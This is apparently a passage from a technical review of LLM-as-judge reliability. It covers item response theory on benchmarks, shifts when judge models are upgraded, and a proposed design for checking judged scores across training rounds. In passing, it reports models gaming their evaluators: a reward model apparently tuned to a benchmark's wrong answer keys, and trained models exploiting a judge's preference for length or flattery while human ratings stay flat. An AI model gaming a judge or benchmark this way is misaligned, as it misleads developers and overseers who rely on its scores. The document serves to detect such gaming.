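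HarmBench is the only test in the table with LLM judges. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B rated each answer, and Stewart and colleagues counted it as a pass only if both gave the top rating. They had only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, sorted into three bands of ability. They set the threshold so high that, in simulations without DIF, only 5% of complete analyses flagged any item. The small share of flagged items therefore partly reflects this strict threshold and the small groups of models. Closed models averaged 0.78 and open-weight models 0.51, yet no item showed DIF between them.

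### Item response theory applied to judges

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested the judge instead of the models it scores. The judged answer takes the place of the test-taker, and its quality, θ, is the trait. The items are four versions of the judge's prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and one with a few synonyms. The probability that prompt p gives answer j at least grade k is

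P(grade ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p(θ_j − β_pk)))

α_p is how sharply grades change with quality under that prompt, and β_pk is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of receiving grade k or higher.

The first phase checks consistency and needs no human ratings. Answers with the same grade should have similar values of θ, and the typical spread within a grade should vary by no more than 10% between prompts. At least 70% of the variation in the estimated θ must come from differences between answers rather than uncertainty in the estimates. The second phase, meant for judges that pass the first, applies the same model to human ratings. It then compares the judge's results with the human results, both in the gap between the best-graded and worst-graded answers and in the distribution of θ.

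None of the seven judges passed the first phase on every criterion. Only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed on the helpfulness of chatbot answers, the criterion closest to instruction following. More detailed instructions often helped. When GPT-4o received these and was asked to reason first, the variation between prompts in its grades for dialogue naturalness fell from 28% to 1%.

A judge can pass and still be biased, because the estimate of θ comes from the judge's own grades. The second phase might not reveal the bias either, because it compares distributions instead of individual answers. In principle, a judge that ranked the answers in the opposite order from people could still match their distribution. Choi and colleagues also report ordinary correlations with human ratings, of 0.2 to 0.5 on text tasks.

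### Agreement with wrong answer keys

Researchers have also used item response theory to identify a model that may be tuned to its test. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) examined seven benchmarks, four of which test judges and reward models by asking them to pick the better answer. Stronger models match the answer key more often on a sound item, so Land and Bikel flagged items where stronger models matched it less often. GPT-5.4 reviewed the labels and classified 81% of the flagged items as having a wrong key or no single best answer.

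One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched the incorrect answer keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for comparable models. Skill at judging can't explain this, and Land and Bikel suggest that either its training data accidentally contained benchmark items or its developers tuned it to the benchmark. The model's answers alone aren't enough to determine which happened. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard have no answer key, so the nearest equivalent to an incorrect key would be a prompt on which people agree that the judge is wrong.

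### Too few models, or too many abilities?

In their paper on item response theory for AI, Jiang and colleagues warn that the usual estimates can be unreliable when there are few models or when the models' abilities don't follow a normal distribution. Zheng and Yang had far more models than most studies and used an approximation that assumes no particular distribution of ability. When they repeated the analysis by fitting the abilities directly to the right and wrong answers, the excess of reversals fell from 16.9 to 7.5 points on BIG-Bench Hard and from 24.4 to 9.2 on MMLU, but it remained significant on all four benchmarks. The effect seems real, but its size depends on the method. The HarmBench comparison is much more vulnerable to this problem because it has only 32 models.

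Apparent DIF can also come from matching models on one score when the test measures several abilities. HarmBench contains direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A model's response to the copyright requests probably depends on what it has memorized as well as on its willingness to refuse. Stewart and colleagues found that estimating a separate ability for each kind of request predicted held-out results much better than estimating one overall ability. When they matched models on these separate abilities, the number of flagged items fell from 13 to 1, and from 17 to 2 in a second test based on logistic regression.

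This supports the objection but doesn't prove it. If one developer had trained its models specifically to refuse copyright requests, matching on copyright scores would count that advantage as ability and remove the flags too. Adding abilities to the statistical model can therefore hide a real bias as well as correct a false alarm.

Zheng and Yang partly answer the objection by modeling many abilities. In five of their ten fits, however, the model predicted held-out answers best with the largest number of abilities they allowed, so δ may still include some real differences in ability. They also tried to replace each low-DIF item with one that drew on almost the same abilities, but the available questions were too different to settle the matter. Under a strict standard of similarity, they found replacements for only 0.2% of the low-DIF scoring weight on MMLU-Pro, and even less on MMLU and BIG-Bench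 Hard.

Even genuine DIF may be part of what a test is meant to measure, as with the fractions on a mathematics test. Zheng and Yang had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 label 250 high-DIF items and 250 matched controls for ten features, such as negation or the need for factual knowledge. None of the features was reliably more common among the high-DIF items. Without an explanation for the DIF, nobody can say which items are unfair, and Zheng and Yang don't recommend removing the high-DIF items or treat the low-DIF score as a better measure.

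### Comparisons over time

None of these studies groups models by training round. The closest, *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, compares model generations. It estimated the difficulty of every item separately for 99 early models, such as Pythia and Llama 2, and 606 recent ones, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.83. Estimation error alone would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.97, so some questions had become easier or harder relative to the others. Successive rounds of one training run might show less change because they share most of their training, or they might show more change on particular prompts if each round targets the same benchmark. Zheng and Yang also cite a 2026 Stanford course project by Keao Xu on how stable item parameters are across model generations and families.

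There is even less evidence on judged scores. HarmBench's judges rated whether finished models refused harmful requests, a narrower task than choosing the better of two blog posts, and nobody trained those models in successive rounds for the study. Zheng and Yang's method would also need an outside anchor to test a judged score across rounds, because their ability term would absorb any style bonus shared by all the prompts.

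## How to test whether a score kept its meaning across training rounds

Nobody appears to have published an item-level comparison of training rounds on a judged benchmark, but a developer who has kept the checkpoints could run one. The simplest explanation to rule out for a difference between rounds is that the judge changed. Companies update and retire the models they host, so a judge can be changed or withdrawn during a training project that lasts for months.

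### What a judge upgrade does to the scores

In October 2026, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had the old and new versions of three open-weight judges grade the same research proposals. The texts never changed, so any difference in the grades came from the judge. They describe the grade that a judge gives to text x as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is the judge's assessment of the text on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight on each criterion, b is a constant, and g turns the total into a grade. An upgrade can change each of these separately. If only b changes, every total shifts by the same amount and the texts keep their order. If w changes, some texts change rank, and no conversion from old grades to new ones can restore the order. If g flattens, the judge gives nearly every text the same grade.

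| Upgrade | Average shift, in standard deviations | Top 30% of texts replaced | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | origin |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 stricter, not significant | 39% | order |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | resolution |

Some of this turnover is noise, because grading the texts twice with the same version also changes which texts are in the top 30%. The upgrades added 12, 35 and 14 percentage points of turnover beyond that noise.

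Comparing average scores misses the worst problems. Gemma 4 was much stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of the proposals and more lenient on the strongest third. Mistral 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same grade, but it still wrote comments specific to each one. When asked only to list defects, it found slightly more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. Rewording the grading instructions restored part of the spread of grades, and on code reviews Mistral 3.2 still told good work from bad. The failure therefore depended on the combination of model, instructions and task.

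Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge before use, with about 200 calls on 48 texts, some with known flaws. They advise against using the judge if more than half of its grades fall on one value or if it barely separates flawed texts from sound ones. If the old and new judges agree on the order of the texts less than each agrees with itself, they recommend keeping the old judge or regrading everything with the new one. If only the overall level of the grades has shifted, they consider it enough to convert the old grades. They set these thresholds after seeing some of their data, then tried them on two further upgrades. For the upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the check correctly detected a shift in level but estimated it at 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.73 on the larger set of proposals.

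*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, an audit from July 2026, compared judges by how often they matched human labels on four datasets. After correcting for 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions, it found a reliable improvement only from the smallest Qwen3 judge to the next size up, and only on two datasets. On the pairwise datasets, each MiniMax release was within 2.2 points of the one before. Judges with equal accuracy still aren't interchangeable, because two judges that each match people on 75% of pairs can disagree with each other on as many as half of them.

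### Telling a changed judge from a changed model

When a score changes during continuous monitoring, the judge, the model or both may have changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes with a fixed set of answers that people have already rated. The current judge regrades these answers at regular intervals, and the developer tracks the gap between its grades and the human ratings. The answers and ratings stay the same when the model changes, so only a change in the judge can change the gap.

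Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 chatbot answers. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge shifted the average grades by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected the change in all 60 streams with 200 rated answers and one regrading for every five new answers, but in 4 streams with 50 rated answers and one regrading for every 20 new answers.

Too few rated answers can also produce the wrong diagnosis. When Li made the judge harsher by 0.25, the method using the smaller set wrongly attributed the change to the model in 48 of 60 streams, because the falling scores triggered an alarm before the method could identify the cause from the regraded answers. With the larger set and a longer wait before deciding, it correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 streams after a real switch to stricter instructions.

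A developer comparing training rounds can avoid this race by regrading the whole set at once. But the developer can't tell from old answers whether new ones fool an unchanged judge more easily, so the study also needs human ratings of the answers from each round.

### Designing the study

The developer starts by holding constant everything that produces the verdict, including the judge's weights and instructions, the baseline's answers and the software that reads the verdicts. An open-weight judge is safer because no company can change it. The judge should see every pair of answers in both orders, because Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that a system wins 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer comes first.

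Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts. Before any training, the developer randomly selects half as the benchmark and reserves the other half, keeping it out of the training data and away from the people who choose the training recipes. Random assignment makes the halves equally difficult on average, which can't be assumed of new prompts written later. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) recounts that accuracy fell by 3 to 15% when researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, largely because the new images differed from the old ones and not because models had adapted to the old test.

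Each training recipe then needs several runs, say four base models with three random seeds each, because the seed alone can change scores substantially. In *CaveBench* (2026), two runs that differed only in their seed scored 35.0% and 41.5% on one group of 200 questions. Two runs of another method had the same overall score but differed by two points on that group. An item-level study with one run per round could easily mistake such differences for effects of training. Seeds sometimes matter little, as in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), where scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.5 points.

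A parallel set of runs, with rewards from a program or from people, would help separate the effects of the judge's rewards from those of training in general. Zhang and Yang used a similar control on a smaller scale. They revised 40 proposals over six rounds with feedback from a judge, and separately revised 20 of them without it. The revisions with feedback improved the grades, but judges from another family scored them only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the revisions without feedback, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.30. They found no sign that the texts had adapted to one judge, but they revised texts rather than training a model, and the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

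The developer should store every answer and verdict from every round so that a later judge can regrade the answers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that total scores can't show whether a gain reflects real improvement or an irrelevant feature of the answers, and that developers routinely discard the data that could show which.

People then rate a random sample of answers from each round without knowing which model or round produced them. They should judge separately whether an answer follows each instruction and which answer is better overall, because these are different qualities. Programs check the explicit constraints. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends collecting at least 30 human labels per condition and tuning the judge's prompt on separate data.

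Ratings from the first round alone aren't enough. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that correcting a judge's bias requires a set of human labels, from which the developer estimates how often the judge accepts correct answers (q₁) and rejects wrong ones (q₀). The usual correction for the share of answers the judge accepts is

corrected accuracy = (acceptance + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

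In Zhou's arithmetic experiment, the judge rejected 34.9% of wrong answers (q₀ = 0.349) and accepted 96.4% of correct ones (q₁ = 0.964) before self-play. After self-play, it accepted 93.8% of all answers. Correcting that rate with the old q₀ and q₁ gives an accuracy of 92%, but the true accuracy was 20%. The judge stayed the same, but its error rates changed because training had changed the answers.

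### Anchor items and the statistical model

People can't rate every answer, so the developer also needs anchor items, which are prompts used to put the unrated answers on the same scale. A prompt can serve as an anchor if answers that get equal scores from human raters or programs have the same chance of winning in every round. The judge's verdicts alone aren't enough to identify such prompts. The developer should choose the anchors using half of the training runs and test the other prompts using the other half, so that the same chance patterns don't affect both steps.

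For prompt i in round t, the model of the judge's verdicts is

logit P(win) = a_iθ + b_i + ρ_t + γ_it + cx + u

As before, θ is the checkpoint's ability, and a_i and b_i are the prompt's discrimination and easiness. The shift ρ_t is the advantage that round t has on all non-anchor prompts beyond what ability explains, and γ_it is its further advantage on prompt i. Both are zero for the anchors. The nuisance trait x could be length, in which case c is the judge's reward for length. The term u covers differences between training runs. If adding x to the model brings a large ρ_t close to zero, length can account for the shift. The estimate of c should come from pairs of answers with the same content but different lengths.

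If the judge rewards length on every prompt, no prompt will qualify as an anchor, and the developer must estimate θ directly from the human ratings and program checks. Noisy ratings make θ a weaker predictor than it should be, so some of the real improvement ends up in ρ_t and looks like judge bias.

An alternative is to model the human and LLM verdicts together. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, provides a template. Its regressions include terms for the grader, the model, the item, the answer's length and combinations such as grader and item. Adding a term for the combination of grader and round would directly estimate how much more the LLM's verdicts shifted in the model's favor across rounds than the human verdicts did.

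Finally, an unrelated judge grades all the stored answers. It should come from another model family and have played no part in the training.

### What the results would mean

| Result after several rounds | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Both judges, human raters and programs show similar gains on old and reserved prompts | The score has kept its meaning, within the margin of error |
| The win rate rises much more on the benchmark's prompts than on the reserved ones | Contamination, or tuning to those prompts |
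| The win rate rises on all prompts, but human ratings stay flat | The judge rewards a trait that training has spread to every answer |
| The judge's gain exceeds the human gain only on some prompts | Item bias, such as a reward for length in explanations |
| Only the training judge's verdicts improve | The answers have come to suit that judge |
| Both judges' verdicts improve, but human ratings don't | The model exploits a weakness the judges share |
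| Programs show a gain, but the judge and raters don't | The model meets constraints at the expense of the rest of the answer |
| Human ratings improve, but the judge's verdicts don't | The judge misses the improvement |

If the judge's scores rose on all prompts but human ratings didn't, the γ terms would stay near zero and the rise would appear in ρ_t, which the developer can't estimate from the judge's verdicts alone. The reserved prompts would show the same rise, because the same judge grades them. The human ratings must also give a precise estimate of the gain, because the true gain could be large even if 50 ratings show no significant gain.

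### Sample size, repeated calls and multiple tests

Anand estimated how large a difference between two systems must be before it exceeds the noise. With n_I prompts, n_J judges and n_R calls per verdict, the threshold is

1.96 × √(2 × [V_SI/n_I + V_SJ/n_J + V_SIJ/(n_I n_J) + V_E/(n_I n_J n_R)])

V_SI measures how much the difference between systems varies by prompt, V_SJ how much it varies by judge, V_SIJ how much it varies by combination of prompt and judge, and V_E the noise between repeated calls. For pairwise verdicts from one judge, Anand puts the threshold at 19.1 percentage points with 30 prompts, 10.1 with Arena-Hard's 500 and 9.8 with AlpacaEval's 805. Of 53 win-rate improvements Anand collected from published papers, 70% were below the threshold for their benchmark's size.

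Going from 500 to 805 prompts hardly helps because V_SJ doesn't depend on the number of prompts. Anand's estimate of 0.0011 for V_SJ implies a threshold of about 9.2 points even with unlimited prompts. A second judge would lower that limit to 6.5. The exact figures are uncertain because the estimate comes from only 11 systems, 19 prompts and four judges.

V_SJ matters when the developer wants a conclusion that other judges would share. A developer who asks only whether one judge's win rate has changed can leave it out and detect smaller differences. Anand treats disagreement between judges as random, but training against one judge raises that judge's scores relative to other judges' scores. With more prompts, the developer would then measure this bias more precisely but not reduce it.

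Repeated calls to the same judge add less noise to a win rate than the choice of prompts does. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges grade identical answers ten times at temperature zero, which is supposed to make a model's output repeatable. The chance that two calls gave different verdicts ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard it was 4.9%. If p is the chance that a call picks the model's answer, two calls disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single verdict. Gemini's verdicts therefore have an average variance of about 0.025. Over 500 prompts, this gives the win rate a standard error of 0.7 points, compared with about 2.2 from the choice of prompts.

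Ayyagari found that, with Gemini as judge, six of the nine neighbouring pairs on a ten-model Arena-Hard leaderboard were too close to separate. Six would still have been too close if the judge had been perfectly consistent. Ayyagari recommends running each judge at least five times so that readers can see how much its scores vary between runs.

Tests of individual prompts need more repetition because they rely on single verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), one call matched the majority of 50 calls 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 calls to reach 95%. But repetition removes only random errors. In the July 2026 audit, using the majority of five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2% of pairs, because the judge usually made the same mistake each time.

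Testing every prompt separately takes a lot of answers. In the earlier Hawaii example, it would have taken roughly 150 answers per round to classify the DIF as large. At that rate, testing 500 prompts across two rounds would take 150,000 answers. At the 5% level, 500 tests would also flag about 25 prompts by chance if none had DIF. Sorting the prompts in advance into perhaps ten groups, such as explanations and requests for brevity, and testing the groups would take fewer answers.

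The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. It ranks m results by p-value and compares the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k/m. In Zhang and Yang's study, the p-value for Gemma's stricter grades on the 48 test texts was 0.045, the third smallest of 11. That is below the usual cutoff of 0.05 but well above the procedure's threshold of 0.014 for that rank.

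Checking results repeatedly as they come in is another form of multiple testing. In Li's simulations, running an ordinary test after every regraded answer gave a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. Methods that allow continuous checking need more data. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) needed about 1,970 human labels to estimate a judge's rate of agreement with Chatbot Arena voters (about 62%) with an interval 7 points wide. An ordinary 95% interval of that width takes about 740 labels when the sample size is fixed in advance.

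### An invented example

Suppose one model goes through three rounds of training on a judge's verdicts. The benchmark has 500 prompts, and another 500 are held in reserve. Human raters compare the model's answers on the benchmark prompts with the baseline's. All figures are invented win rates.

| Measurement | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, raw | 40% | 48% | 55% | 60% | 20 points |
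| Judge, answers edited to equal length | 40% | 46% | 50% | 51% | 11 |
| Judge, reserved prompts | 40% | 47% | 53% | 56% | 16 |
| Human raters | 40% | 46% | 48% | 47% | 7 |

The judge and the raters nearly agree through the first round. After that, the win rate rises another 12 points according to the judge and 1 point according to the raters. A developer who looked only at the judge's scores would keep training, although most of the improvement the raters noticed came in round 1.

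Each row changes only one condition, so the same points can disappear in more than one row. The 20 points therefore can't be divided into 9 for length, 4 for familiarity with the prompts and 7 for real improvement. Suppose the judge's win rate in round 3 is 49% on reserved prompts at equal length. Making both changes together then removes 11 points from the raw gain, less than the 13 obtained by adding the separate reductions, because longer answers helped less on the reserved prompts than on the old ones.

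Subtracting the other effects from the total gain also doesn't give the human gain. Raters may like longer answers too, so part of their 7 points could come from length. The judge may also reward something that none of the rows removes, such as flattery, in which case the edited answers and reserved prompts would still show a gain with the judge but not with human raters.

The gains in this example are also uncertain. If each answer gets one rating and the verdicts on different answers are independent, the 95% margins of error are about 6 points for each gain and 9 points for the difference between them. The judge's gain therefore exceeds the human gain by about 4 to 22 points. This is enough to conclude that the score has lost some of its meaning, but the true human gain could be anywhere from 1 to 13 points.

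Under the same assumptions, a study needs about 450 prompts, each rated before and after training, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point difference. It needs about 3,000 to have the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference. These figures are for a single training run, and adding prompts can't show how much the difference would vary between runs.

### Costs and the risk of reusing a check

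The LLM verdicts will usually cost far less than the twelve training runs. Training four base models with three seeds each, and saving a checkpoint after each of three rounds, gives 36 checkpoints, or 40 with the base models. Judging their answers to 1,000 prompts in both orders takes 80,000 verdicts. At the price Li reports for a short grading call, about $0.0016, that would cost roughly $125 per judge, though pairs of long answers would cost several times as much.

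Human ratings are also expensive, but the developer can spread them across the runs. Rating 100 prompts from the start and end of each run takes 1,600 ratings, because runs with the same base model share a starting point. The developer can reduce this number somewhat by averaging the judge's verdicts over all prompts, then adding the average of the human verdict minus the judge's verdict on the rated prompts. If human and judge verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, 100 ratings used this way are worth at most about 133 human ratings used alone. The rated answers must come from the same round as the answers being scored.

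Human ratings are an imperfect standard for checking LLM scores. In a collection of machine-written summaries, Anand found that expert raters disagreed about which systems were better more than LLM judges did, and crowd workers disagreed even more. However, the LLM judges' consistency does not make them accurate. When Anand used more judges and more summaries, the reliability of the LLM scores rose from 0.71 to 0.96, while their rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. Programmatic checks avoid disagreement between raters but cover only what someone can write a rule for.

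Every reserved check becomes less independent once developers use it to make choices. Suppose a developer picks the highest-scoring of ten equally good checkpoints on the 500 reserved prompts. If each score has a standard error of 2.2 points and the errors are independent, the winner's score will be about 3.4 points too high on average. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this the winner's curse. It recommends estimating the selection procedure's average performance on fresh data, across the versions it might choose, instead of the winning version's score.

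*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) points out that even when the scores are hidden, the decision to keep or reject a version reveals something about the reserved test. Its method divides the permitted error rate among all possible histories of such decisions. Ten yes-or-no decisions have 1,024 possible histories, so dividing a 5% error rate evenly would leave about 0.005% for each. The paper also notes that reusing a test has often caused less overfitting in practice than the theory allows. That eases the concern that a version scored well through luck with particular prompts, but not the concern that it adapted to the judge. The last check should therefore use prompts that no earlier decision depended on, and new human ratings that the developer collects after choosing the final checkpoint.
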